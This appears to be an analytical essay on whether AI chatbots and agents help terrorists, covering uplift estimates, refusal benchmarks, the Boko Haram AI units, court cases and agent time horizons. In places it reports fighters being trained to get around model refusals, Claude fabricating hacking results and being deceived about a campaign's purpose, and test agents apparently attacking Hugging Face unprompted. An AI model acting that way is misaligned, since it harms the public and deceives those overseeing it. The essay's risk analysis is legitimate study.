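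Zhang's proposed attacker profile has six attributes, each with four or five levels. He takes the levels mainly from research on terrorism, weapons programmes and computer security. The spending levels, for example, draw on a study of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000 in today's money. The three attackers below are invented, but their descriptions follow Zhang's levels.

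| Attribute | Lone novice | Organised group | Insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication with AI | Ordinary chat interface | Builds tools around models | Ordinary chat interface |
| Prior knowledge of the field | Little or none | Some specific expertise | Can work and troubleshoot alone |
| Organisational capacity | Alone | 30 to 100 people under central command | Alone |
| Infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Its own laboratory | An employer's laboratory |
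| Money | Under $1,000 | $1 million to $10 million | $1,000 to $50,000 |
| Time | One to six months | More than six months | One week to one month |

Suppose that all three could use a model that answers 85% of technical questions correctly, like GPT-Rosalind-6 on the more generous of its two scores. When a problem comes up, an attacker either knows the answer already or asks the model. In the second case, the attacker also has to ask the right question and recognise a good answer. The chance of ending up with the right answer is then

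P(right answer) = *k* + (1 − *k*) × 0.85 × *r*

where *k* is the chance that the attacker already knows the answer, and *r* is the chance that the attacker can make use of a correct answer from the model. The values of *k* and *r* below are also invented.

| Attacker | *k* | *r* | With the model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone novice | 10% | 40% | 41% | 31 points |
| Group's scientist | 50% | 80% | 84% | 34 points |
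| Insider | 90% | 95% | 98% | 8 points |

The novice has the most to learn but can't use much of what the model offers, so the half-trained scientist gains slightly more. Chan and colleagues expect something similar, because people with basic university training in biology can ask more precise questions and check the answers. The insider gains little. Nobody in the table has yet grown or built anything, and the differences grow once they try. A novice with 41% of the answers has no laboratory to try them in, while the group can divide the work among its members. The insider needed the fewest answers and already has a laboratory.

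Different attackers therefore need different tests. Zhang gives the example of a radicalised graduate researcher with access to a university laboratory. He suggests testing a model's value to this person with planning tasks and participants who have doctorates, since a knowledge quiz would mostly measure help that the researcher doesn't need. Chan and colleagues also want evaluators to report uplift separately for different kinds of user.

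Attackers also differ in which models they can access. OpenAI gives GPT-Rosalind-6 only to organisations that can show a legitimate purpose and control who uses it. This should keep out the novice and the group, who would have to use some other model or Astra, which has a higher refusal rate. It would do much less to stop the insider, whose employer may well be an approved customer.

Zhang's scheme shows these differences, but its six attributes leave out secrecy and trust as well as intent. His scale of organisational capacity ranks a group of 50 above a group of five because the larger group can specialise and recover from setbacks. The scale doesn't account for the risk that comes with having ten times as many people who might talk. Evaluators who want to represent a terrorist group would have to add that risk themselves.

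### What does the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark measure?

Most capability tests concern biology, although most terrorists use guns and bombs. The test of 27 models that Bergen cites also covers more familiar methods. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) announced the test in July. It used almost 2,500 prompts based on real terrorist uses of AI, and its main finding was that a third of the responses, in the non-profit's judgement, gave usable help beyond what a web search would easily find. Models refused outright 57% of the time. In another 15% of cases, they began with a refusal but then supplied the content.

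The figure of a third is an average over very different models. Two of the 27 were open models with their safety training removed, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Assuming every model faced the same prompts and every compliant answer counted as usable, the other 25 averaged about 28%. Responses also varied by subject, with models refusing about 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about knives or obtaining firearms.

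The benchmark mainly measures whether a model is willing to help and how useful the judges think its help is, rather than whether an attacker would succeed. A knowledgeable model that refuses can score better than a weaker model that complies. Tech Against Terrorism itself says that a refusal rate is not a safety rating, because it matters more how harmful a model's help is than how often it refuses.

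This test simulates an attacker who asks one question in English and gives up if the model refuses. Real users can try again, which is why Tech Against Terrorism calls its result a conservative floor. The result is reasonable as a floor on the amount of help available, since the test's first version covers only 26 of the 151 uses the organisation has identified. It is less clearly a floor on the number of attacks, because a detailed answer about knives may not make someone more dangerous if they already know how to use one.

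Other tests measure refusals on biology. *BioTIER* (2026) mixes high-risk requests with harmless ones, because a model that refused everything would be safe but useless to scientists. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of the high-risk prompts and answered 99% of the safe ones correctly. The best-performing models refuse more than 90% of the high-risk prompts. These percentages measure a model's safeguards, which a developer can improve without making the model less knowledgeable.

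### What evaluators say the tests are for

Evaluators can fairly reply that critics expect capability tests to do something they weren't designed to do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that also helped fund the Hong trial, accepts that information may not be enough for someone without a laboratory and dangerous materials. It therefore says that crossing a threshold for information uplift should mainly prompt further assessment or more safeguards.

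On this view a test is an early warning. Safeguards take time to build, so a developer that waited for evidence of a real plot might act too late, and it can't withdraw model weights that are already public. A false alarm costs money and annoys legitimate researchers, but missing a real threat could lead to many deaths, so it makes sense to set the test to give a warning well before an attack is likely. But a test designed this way will often give a warning when the danger is low, so it would be a mistake to read each warning as a forecast of an attack.

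Developers also can't observe intent. Before release, a model has no public users to study. After release, a company that runs the model on its own computers can see what people ask but often not why, because a virology student and a plotter may ask the same question. A company that publishes its model's weights may not see the questions either. Governments know more about who is dangerous, and War on the Rocks argues they should share more intelligence with AI developers.

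Evaluators also use tests to set an upper limit on what a model adds. If people fail with a good laboratory, plenty of time and a model that never refuses, a terrorist in a rented house will probably fail too. This reasoning is sound as long as the test is easier than a real plot in every important way. The Hong trial didn't meet that condition, because its participants couldn't get outside help and many used the models poorly. A stricter test would pair novices with people skilled at using models and give them more time.

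Such limits are getting harder to set as models improve. Anthropic warned in February 2026 that it might soon be difficult or impossible to rule out, with current methods, that a model has reached the next capability threshold. Once a model answers nearly every question correctly, testers won't learn much more about the danger by asking harder ones. A realistic trial may also take so long that the model is replaced before the trial ends.

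## What have terrorists done with AI so far?

Terrorists have used AI models mainly to make propaganda, but there is now good evidence that some also use them to plan attacks and improve conventional weapons such as guns, bombs and drones. No public case appears to show that a model brought a terrorist group closer to a working CBRN weapon. Even for conventional attacks, it is much easier to show that someone used a model than that the attack would have gone differently without it.

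### What groups reveal online

Until recently, researchers mostly had to infer how terrorists used AI from what the groups and their supporters posted. *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (Wells, 2025) drew on this evidence and described adoption as slow, ad hoc and experimental. For example, Islamic State's Afghan branch used AI-generated news bulletins to claim attacks in March and May 2024, but did not do so regularly. Only about 2% of posts on X by British far-right groups and personalities in early 2025 contained AI-generated content.

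Wells, who used to head research at the UN's counter-terrorism directorate, compares terrorists with organised criminals, who took up AI faster, for fraud, sexual images and hacking. He doubts that cost, skill or rigid leadership explains the difference, because many AI tools are free and easy to use, and some old, hierarchical criminal groups have adopted them. He thinks one reason may be that AI had not helped terrorists much. The comparison is useful, but it sets a slightly unfair standard for judging AI, because fraud consists largely of writing convincing messages, which is what these models do best. Fraud is also more visible because victims report it.

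In June 2025, GNET (2025), a research network on extremism and technology, found "little sophistication" in African groups' use of AI. It cited a report that Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP) used AI to edit videos and written messages. A year later, former ISWAP members gave a very different account.

### Twenty-seven former members of Boko Haram

Boko Haram is a jihadist movement in northeast Nigeria that has split into two rival factions, ISWAP and Jama'at Ahl as-Sunnah lid-Da'wah wa'l-Jihad (JAS). Antonia Juelich, who studies technology and terrorism at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, interviewed 27 former members of the two factions. She held 57 interviews, all face to face, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. In a France 24 report republished as Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for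 acts of terror*, she says that even after almost a decade of work on the subject, she needed to build a lot of trust before people would talk. Her study, *God has helped us, and so will AI*, came out on 10 July 2026, according to ASIS's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*.

The former members said foreign jihadists, including people linked to Islamic State, had come to their camps to teach them about AI. Those from ISWAP described repeated sessions between 2023 and 2025, one of which brought together 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters from across the group's territory. The trainers came from Iraq, Afghanistan, North Africa and elsewhere. They demonstrated chatbots on a big screen, handed out laptops, set up accounts and offered further help afterwards. They also taught selected users how to get answers the models were supposed to refuse. JAS received training through different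 jihadist contacts.

Both factions then set up AI units. A former JAS commander described one with 23 members who worked in a solar-powered room, according to an Al Jazeera report relayed in NDTV's *God Helped Us, So Will AI*. The units included engineers, weapons specialists and bomb-makers. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the models themselves, so they sent questions to a commander or the unit and received answers back.

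The questions covered most of what an insurgent army does. Members used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek to identify captured equipment, repair weapons, improve explosives and adapt commercial drones. When commanders asked one AI specialist how to operate unfamiliar guns, he told them, "Just ask Grok". In another case, a fighter wore a chest camera into battle, and a commander at the base gave the footage to ChatGPT and sent back new instructions. After attacks, the groups asked models what had gone wrong.

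### Did AI make Boko Haram more dangerous?

The former members thought AI had made the group more effective. One said that its bombs became more powerful after it consulted AI about their ingredients. Another said that the group had once sent 200 fighters on an attack and lost 60 of them, and that it had learned from AI that sending 20 sometimes makes more sense.

As HSToday notes, the study does not measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities or claim that it made otherwise impossible attacks possible. Comparing the group's bombs before and after it used AI would not show how much AI helped either, because other things changed at the same time. Juelich thinks jihadist groups spread knowledge of AI through the channels they had long used to share weapons skills and battlefield tactics. The bombs may therefore have improved partly because of human teachers or practice. The group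 could have learned to send fewer men without a chatbot, although by this man's account it had not learned this from its losses alone.

Nigerian forces dug trenches around their bases to stop attacks by Boko Haram fighters on motorcycles, and the group asked a chatbot how to respond. Even with its advice, the fighters had to practise, and there were deaths in the motorcycle training, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. This suggests that one former fighter, quoted in Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), was too optimistic when he said, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy."

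Interviews can reveal activity that never appears online, but they depend on what people remember and want to say. A former fighter may exaggerate to impress a researcher. Since the factions restricted access to AI, some members may have known about it mainly from their commanders. One interviewee said of the models, "We believe it knows everything", and people who trust the models that much are poor judges of whether their advice is good.

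Still, people from two rival factions described similar units and training, so they are unlikely to have invented the whole story. The interviews are quite strong evidence that Boko Haram organised itself to use AI, but much weaker evidence that AI changed its results.

The exact period the interviewees described is less clear, because sources date the interviews differently. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates them to 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025, while the Washington Examiner dates them to 2025 and 2026. France 24 says the latest took place in mid-2025. Whichever dates are right, much of the experience the interviews cover must have been with models that are now out of date. Current models could give better advice, but they might also refuse more of the group's requests, and the study did not test whether the group's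 methods would still work.

### Attackers who left chat logs

Police and court records can be more precise than interviews because investigators sometimes recover the suspect's conversation with the AI. However, prosecutors have to prove that a suspect committed a crime, and usually have no reason to prove that he needed AI to do it. Four cases from 2025 show the difference between these two kinds of proof.

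| Case | Reported use of AI | Evidence that AI mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion in Las Vegas, January | Planning | Weak; the attacker was a trained soldier |
| Bombing in Palm Springs, May | Questions about explosives | Unclear; he also had a human helper |
| School stabbing in Pirkkala, Finland, May | Writing a manifesto and preparing | Weak; the attack needed little technical knowledge |
| Explosive thrown onto New York subway tracks, June | Help making the device | Only the suspect's own claim |

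The most serious bomb exploded in Palm Springs, California, where Guy Edward Bartkus attacked a fertility clinic, killing himself and injuring four other people. Federal prosecutors said records from an AI chat application showed him researching explosives. They also accused Daniel Park of sending him large amounts of material for a bomb and of experimenting with explosives at his home. Park died in custody in June 2025, so the claims never went to trial.

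If the prosecutors were right, Bartkus had a supplier, a collaborator and a place to practise. Without the model's answer, he might have been unable to continue, or he might have learned the same thing from Park or an ordinary website. To tell which, investigators would need to know what he already knew when he asked, and whether he changed the bomb because of the answer.

Wells concluded that AI did not appear to have given the attackers in the other three cases anything they would have struggled to get elsewhere. He also thought it was unclear whether at least two of the cases were terrorism.

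### Counting the cases

Tech Against Terrorism keeps a tracker of public cases in which AI served as an "operational assistant". By July 2026 it had more than 30 cases, involving at least 11 AI tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. This is useful evidence that the practice is no longer confined to a few people or one chatbot. The deaths occurred in attacks where someone used AI, but AI didn't necessarily cause them. The tracker also covers violent extremism and "mass violence", so its total isn't a count of terrorist attacks. The announcement of these figures doesn't list the cases, so it is hard to check what AI contributed to each.

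Such counts will probably rise even if AI makes no difference to terrorism. Suppose 100 people carry out attacks every year, and the share who use chatbots rises from 10% to 50% because everyone is using them more. A tracker would record 50 cases instead of 10, although the number of attacks had not changed. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, predicts roughly this pattern in DW's *Could AI help al-Qaida and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026). He expects many more attacks to involve AI, but doubts that AI will make attacks much more frequent or more successful.

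Like the databases of CBRN incidents, trackers also leave out plots that nobody discovers or discloses, and security agencies often don't reveal how a plotter used AI. *AI and Bomb Plots*, a technical report from GovAI, argues that AI could make plotters harder to detect by giving them better advice about avoiding arrest or by reducing their need to contact other people. If so, the cases in which AI helped most may be the least likely to appear in a tracker. But using a chatbot can also expose a plotter, because the company may keep a record of the conversation.

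AI developers can see some of these conversations, and several publish reports on the misuse they find. OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 reports dealt mostly with hacking, fraud and influence campaigns, but that doesn't show that terrorists rarely use the companies' models. A developer can report only what it recognises and chooses to publish, and it can't see what people do with a rival's chatbot or with an open model on their own computer. If Boko Haram's trained users got around the safeguards as often as they claimed, the companies may have missed many of their conversations.

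### Slow adoption or hidden adoption?

Wells published his article ten months before Juelich's study and relied on public cases. He may be right about those cases but wrong in his broader conclusion that adoption has been slow. When GNET reported that ISWAP was using AI to edit videos, the group had already been training commanders in AI since 2023, according to former members. A group has good reasons to publish its videos and hide its training, so a researcher who sees only the videos will underestimate how much it uses AI for attacks.

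In an AFP interview in eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, Juelich says AI adoption has been "much faster, more extensive and more systematic than we thought". That is a fair conclusion about Boko Haram. ASIS reports that she also infers that other Islamic State affiliates received similar training. The foreign trainers make this plausible, but Boko Haram had camps where 23 people could work on AI together, which would be much harder for a small cell in a European city.

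Researchers from Tech Against Terrorism infiltrated an online forum that supports Islamic State, where members were teaching one another to use AI and obtain information about weapons, according to Dnews' *«Απλώς ρώτα το Grok»*. Yuri Neves and Emily Klein of Moonshot, an organisation that works against online threats, found extremists sharing the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. Both findings are further evidence of demand for AI, though the subscribers could be paying for help with propaganda.

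The two sides disagree less about what AI does for an attacker. CSIS expects its effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Graig Klein, a terrorism specialist at Leiden University, calls AI a "force multiplier" and thinks it is more likely to improve existing methods than to create new types of attack, a view he believes Juelich's interviews support. Adam Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, accepts that a determined person can find most of the information without AI. He worries more about speed, and about chatbots that answer follow-up questions, which he compares to a "bomb-making coach" instead of a manual.

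An efficiency gain can still kill many people. If an insurgency carries out 100 attacks a year that kill an average of five people each, making those attacks 10% deadlier would kill another 50 people a year. This wouldn't be a new kind of terrorism, and the increase might be too small to notice because the number of deaths in a war varies anyway. AI could therefore already be getting people killed without having transformed terrorism. Juelich's evidence doesn't prove that this is happening, but it makes it reasonable to take the possibility seriously.

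### Why CBRN programmes need a separate count

Juelich argues that the focus on CBRN scenarios leads people to overlook what terrorists already do with AI, and Heath similarly objects that developers' risk frameworks concentrate on catastrophes. But Boko Haram's bombs are not evidence that AI is helping terrorists make biological weapons.

Boko Haram had experience with bombs and guns before it used chatbots. It could try a suggestion, see the result and ask again. A group starting a biological programme would lack that experience and, like Aum, would not get such quick feedback. So the kind of advice that helps a group improve a working bomb could be of little use to one that has never made a biological weapon.

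Better conventional weapons may even make a group less interested in unfamiliar ones. In the earlier hypothetical example, a group switched from bombing to biology when AI raised the biological attack's expected deaths to 40, above the bombing's 30. But if the same model also raised the bombing's chance of success from 50% to 75%, the bombing's expected deaths would rise to 45 and the group would keep using bombs.

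The Boko Haram interviews suggest that a terrorist group can recruit people to work with AI, pay for several models and get answers that developers meant to withhold. A group with a CBRN programme would need to do the same. Some former members also said they were open to mass-casualty weapons. However, the group's known use of AI remains conventional, and ADF Magazine reports that neither faction has acquired CBRN weapons.

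The absence of a public CBRN case is only mildly reassuring, because few groups would attempt such a programme and those that did would hide it. A record of a group that was stuck on a technical problem, asked an AI model, and then solved it would be more telling. Former Boko Haram members say this happened with the group's conventional weapons, but there is not yet a public record of it happening in a terrorist CBRN programme.

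## Could AI agents supply the organisation that terrorist groups lack?

Boko Haram asked chatbots for advice, and people did everything else. AI agents can also carry out tasks, so they could probably take over much of a terrorist group's desk work. There is little evidence so far that they could take over its physical work, which is where most secret weapons programmes stalled.

### The argument for substitution

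A leader with a long project needs helpers, any of whom might steal, quit or talk to the police. Watching them creates records and messages that the police can find, so the leader has to trade secrecy against control, as Shapiro describes. AI agents might avoid much of this problem. They don't need to be recruited or paid, and they wouldn't boast about the plot to friends or relatives. Copies of an agent can also share everything they know, which people in separate cells can't do.

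Agents might also give a leader better information. Soviet scientists faked results and Endo blamed the sprayer because they had something to lose by failing. An agent has no career or rank to protect, so it could report a failed step at once. A leader could read a full log of its work instead of relying on expense reports from people he distrusted. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* argues that AI combines the adaptability of human guidance with the security of working alone. It predicts that capable agents will increase both the number of attempted attacks and the share that succeed, but that physical obstacles will limit the severity of attacks.

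How much this helps depends on how many of the jobs an agent can do. In the invented group described earlier, each member had a 20% chance of having any one skill and a 10% chance of exposing the group. Suppose its project needs a desk skill, such as designing an experiment, and a hands-on skill, such as carrying it out.

| What the agents supply | Best number of people | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
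| Nothing | 7 | 30% |
| The desk skill, half the time | 6 | 34% |
| The desk skill, always | 5 | 40% |
| Both skills, always | 1 | 90% |

Even if agents did all the desk work perfectly, they would replace only two members of the team, because the group would still need someone with practical manual skill. One person could carry out the plot alone only if the agents also supplied the last missing skill. The argument that agents could replace people is therefore much stronger if agents can do nearly everything than if they can do most things.

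A real weapons programme has more than two jobs. The next table divides its organisation into eight.

| Job | What an agent could take over | Evidence so far | What still needs people or places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Drafting and revising plans | Good on well-defined software tasks, poor on open-ended ones | Choosing a realistic goal |
| Specialist advice | Answering technical questions at any hour | Strong on written tests, inconclusive in a large laboratory trial | Recognising a bad answer |
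| Division of labour | Running many digital tasks at once | Strong for one state-backed hacking campaign | Physical tasks |
| Correcting errors | Checking data, reporting failures | Mixed, since agents sometimes report successes that never happened | Testing the actual product |
| Finance and procurement | Fraud and paperwork | Common in ordinary crime, thin for terrorists | Somebody to receive the goods |
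| Physical work | Directing laboratory robots | Harmless experiments in professional laboratories | A laboratory, materials and repairs |
| Secrecy | Replacing people who might talk | No direct test | Hiding the site, purchases and records |
| Commitment | Encouraging a lonely attacker | A few individual cases | Comrades, or unusual resolve |

### How long a task can an agent finish?

Weapons programmes take months or years, so an agent that loses track of its task after an hour would be of little use in running one. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has a rough measure of endurance called the 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert would need, at which an agent should succeed half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a horizon of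 four minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The second figure is very uncertain, with a METR range of 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the test.

The trend has continued since. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, November 2026) reports new results on capabilities that matter for AI research, and its title adds that these are getting harder to measure.

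People often misread the time horizon, and METR (2026) published a list of its limits in January. A 12-hour horizon means that an agent has a 50% chance of completing a job that would take a skilled person 12 hours. The agent usually finishes much faster, so the figure does not mean that it can work alone for 12 hours. The figure also applies mainly to software. For tasks that involve looking at a computer screen and clicking on things, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter. If that gap held for Opus 4.6, its 12-hour horizon would be 7 to 18 minutes. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

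An agent that succeeds half the time is good enough for some jobs, but METR notes that tasks where reliability is critical and results are hard to check may need a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating. Suppose a project has 20 steps and an agent gets each one right 80% of the time. If nobody can tell which steps failed, the chance that all 20 are right is about 1%. If the agent can see each failure and try that step once more, the chance rises to 44%, and with two more tries it is 85%. Software failures usually show up within seconds, so agents can get through a long task by retrying the steps that fail, whereas Aum's biologists never learned which step was failing.

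METR's tasks also differ from a plot in ways that make agents look more capable than they would be in one. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists several that METR acknowledges: a program can score every task, no task involves dealing with other agents, and few tasks penalise mistakes. Someone building a weapon in secret has to deal with suppliers and neighbours, and a single mistake may end the plot.

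When METR added open-ended tasks in November, the results were less impressive. It asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google have released on their own use of AI to argue that agents manage much shorter tasks in real work than the benchmark suggests, and that the gap is growing. In another experiment, METR gave agents up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model. Two of the six made real improvements, of about 1% and 1.5%, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The people who had worked on the same problem said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

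Much of running a weapons programme is deciding which ideas to drop, and an agent that writes excellent code may be bad at that. Past gains also don't show how soon agents will handle projects lasting several months. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results from 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for them than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Further tenfold increases could be harder or easier than the second.

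### A hacking team made mostly of software

The best evidence that agents can replace staff comes from espionage. In mid-September 2025 the AI company Anthropic detected a group using its Claude models to break into other organisations' computers, and concluded that the Chinese state was sponsoring the group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organisations and got into a handful of them. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

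Agents did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the major steps, such as moving from looking at a system to attacking it. In one typical stage, the agents worked for one to four hours, and then a person spent two to ten minutes reading the results and approving the next stage. Software divided the work among several copies of Claude, much as a middle manager might in a small organisation. The agents kept detailed notes, so a new operator could take over without a briefing.

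Anthropic was describing misuse of its own product, and outsiders can't easily check its percentages, which it estimated from patterns of activity. It also saw only what the group did with Claude, and the group may have done a good deal of work elsewhere. But even if Claude's true share of the work was well below 80%, a few operators ran intrusions that would once have required a larger team.

Anthropic thinks that less experienced and poorer groups might now be able to mount attacks on this scale. The campaign is weak evidence for that. Its operators were professionals backed by a government, and they had built the system that directed the agents. They could also recognise bad work. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by claiming to have obtained login details that did not work, which an experienced hacker would discover by trying them. Terrorists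 have had much less success at hacking. RSIS's *When AI Agents Recruit* reports that Islamic State's hacking team of 2016 and 2017 mostly defaced websites and stole data.

The consequences of getting caught would also be different for terrorists. Over the following ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts it found and told the authorities. This was probably just an expensive nuisance for the hackers, because a state can shield them from arrest. Terrorists discovered in the same way could have gone to prison.

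Most of what made the campaign efficient also doesn't apply to a physical weapon. The hackers used free, standard tools, and another copy of an agent cost them little. But ten more copies of an agent don't give a group a second laboratory or make a microbe grow faster. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* rates its prediction that AI will improve coordination between violent groups as its least certain, because there is no case yet of AI enabling a joint effort that wasn't possible before.

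### Can robots do the laboratory work?

AI models already direct part of the work in some biology done by machines. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had helped to design and run more than 36,000 experiments on making proteins without living cells. The experiments improved on the previous best result by 40%, according to *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026). Chan and colleagues describe BioMARS, a two-armed robot directed by AI models, which looked after growing cells about as well as people do by hand. The novices in the Hong trial had to learn that skill by practice, so the robot's success supports the case for substitution.

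But these systems operated within professional laboratories. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) points out that an experiment can involve an agent even when people prepare the samples and carry out much of the rest. In its proposed system, the agent chooses which measurements to take within preset limits, while other software controls the instruments. *Clarus* (2026) adds that existing systems mostly automate work inside one familiar laboratory or one provider's service. Someone chose and installed that laboratory's equipment and fixes it when it jams. A group with a robot in a rented house would need someone to do the same work and keep it secret.

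RAND has tested agents on the digital work that comes before an experiment. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on seven leading models to choose the right specialised biology software and to run it. Many of the models scored around 80% when asked which program performs a certain function, but all of them did worse when the question described a realistic project. Most could run the software, but not every time, and they often failed because they mishandled data or made mistakes in working on their own. Giving an agent more biological information did not reliably help. Lee and colleagues conclude that even a user who knows a lot of biology may find it hard to predict what an agent needs to be told.

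They still think agents may make such software usable by non-experts, and other work supports this. In a second RAND test, summarised in *Frontier LLMs can design functional DNA sequences for benchtop synthesis* (2026), an agent designed DNA for a harmless fluorescent protein. The agent's laboratory instructions needed only minor changes, and the resulting bacteria glowed green. Agents can therefore produce designs that work in practice, at least in an easy case with competent people doing the lab work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) says agents may increasingly connect these pieces, from planning an experiment to adjusting it after the results come in. How well they connect the pieces will matter more than their skill at any one of them.

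A group without a laboratory could try to hire one. Some companies use robots to run experiments for customers, who can send their instructions over the internet from another country. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) warns that this makes sophisticated experiments easier for people without training, and that checks on what customers order are still largely voluntary. But the group would have to deal with a company that doesn't share its aims, and some companies do check. *Safe-SDL* (2026) gives the example of Emerald Cloud Lab, which verifies its users and compares their commands with a list of authorised experiments.

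Researchers disagree about how much a lack of organisation holds terrorists back. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) think others exaggerate the difficulty of practical work. They cite Anders Breivik, a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. Breivik, who killed 77 people in 2011, had no organisation or AI model to help him, so his case shows that one patient person can sometimes do what looks like work for a team. It is weaker evidence about biology, because an explosive is much easier to check, and Breivik killed most of his victims with guns. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* argues instead that threat assessments overrate written knowledge and underrate the work of fitting a programme's stages together and keeping its people and equipment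 working as a system.

Both could be right about different attackers. Chan and colleagues expect lone actors to gain mainly information and help with troubleshooting, while organised groups can pool their skills and apply what they learn in facilities they already have. If so, agents may do more to strengthen organisations than to replace them. Islamic State is the obvious worry, because it had laboratories and staff but not enough expertise. An isolated extremist with the same agents would have more or less the expertise needed, but no facilities in which to use it.

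### Honest mistakes and missing comrades

Fear is only one cause of false reports, which weakens the substitution argument's premise that agents will report failure because they have nothing to fear. Claude had nothing to fear from the hackers, yet it reported successes to them that had not occurred. A novice who can't judge such a claim is in much the same position as Joyu at Endo's microscope. He could ask a second agent to check the first, which would catch careless errors. But two copies of one model may well share a misconception, and their agreement would then make him more confident in a wrong answer.

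A terrorist group also couldn't be certain that AI agents would obey it. OpenAI concluded that agents it was testing had probably attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, although nobody had told them to.

Besides supplying labour, terrorist groups keep their members from giving up. Aum's members kept each other at work through faith, fear and shared guilt. CSIS observes that many attacks fail because of stress, inexperience or poor logistics, and concludes that AI "does not replace organizational infrastructure". Someone who works with software alone can quit without disappointing comrades or being pursued by them.

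A chatbot might fill part of that gap. Jaswant Singh Chail, who set out to kill Queen Elizabeth II in 2021, had become romantically attached to a chatbot that reinforced his wish to do it. In 2024 Singapore detained two teenagers who had pledged allegiance to Islamic State after long conversations with chatbots. RSIS, which describes these cases, says that the extremist beliefs came first in each and that there is no evidence yet of anyone using chatbots for radicalisation in an organised way. Encouraging a young man towards a single act of violence is also easier than keeping him at tedious laboratory work for a year. (RSIS is more concerned that agents could find and befriend recruits on a recruiter's behalf. That would make groups larger, which is the reverse of substitution.)

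Money is a weaker objection. CSIS expects terrorists to use AI for fraud involving fake charities and forged documents, but to be worse at it than professional criminals. An agent could therefore plausibly help a poor group raise money. But Aum was rich and its sarin factory still failed, so money would solve only part of the problem.

### What changes on the user's own computer?

Anthropic discovered the espionage campaign because it could see how people were using its models, even though the hackers had deceived Claude about the purpose of the work. A plotter who uses a company's AI agents therefore runs the risk that the company will report him, as a human helper might. But one company's agents could replace several human helpers, so the plotter could still end up with fewer potential informants.

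A plotter can avoid even that risk by downloading a model. CSIS counted 368,944 text-generating models on the sharing site Hugging Face on 26 May 2026 and thinks the newest are probably not far behind those of the big AI companies. Many of the models on the site come from developers who had little reason to add safeguards. Nobody outside can watch how a person uses a downloaded model or cut off his access to it. The objection that AI companies would notice a plot therefore applies only to plotters who use the big commercial services.

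Stored records remain even when the company is gone. An agent on a long project needs notes of what it has tried, as the espionage agents did, or it will repeat its mistakes. If the agent runs on a private computer, those notes are in the plotter's home. Police who searched it would find a fuller account of the project than ETA's papers gave the French, and they wouldn't need an informer to explain it. Destroying the notes would erase the agent's memory of the work. A lone plotter therefore still faces the trade-off that Shapiro found in terrorist groups, although it matters only if the police have some reason to search.

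Running a model privately doesn't help a plotter recognise its errors, and the errors may be worse if the model is weaker than the best commercial one. It doesn't provide comrades either. The plotter still needs materials, equipment and a place to work, and getting them brings him into contact with people who might become suspicious. The largest models also need expensive hardware, which he may have to buy from a dealer who could become suspicious too.

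The objections that hold up best are therefore the ones least related to AI. They would fail only if agents learned to run a physical project in which an untrained person does the manual work, and to tell that person truthfully when it had gone wrong.

### What would show that agents are replacing people?

To show that agents supply organisation, investigators would need to find smaller groups carrying out harder tasks. A rise in the number of plotters who use agents would prove little, as with chatbots. Investigators could compare plots of similar technical difficulty from before and after capable agents became available, to see whether the later ones involved fewer people. Serious CBRN plots are so rare that this comparison might take decades. Studying hacking gangs would give an answer sooner because there are many more of them, but only about digital work.

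It could be quicker to run an experiment in which researchers give the same harmless laboratory project to teams of four people and to individuals with AI agents. All participants would have to order their own supplies, set up their own equipment and deal with whatever went wrong over several months. If the individuals did as well as the teams, the agents would be supplying organisation as well as answers. The Hong trial could not test this because the researchers did the organising themselves.

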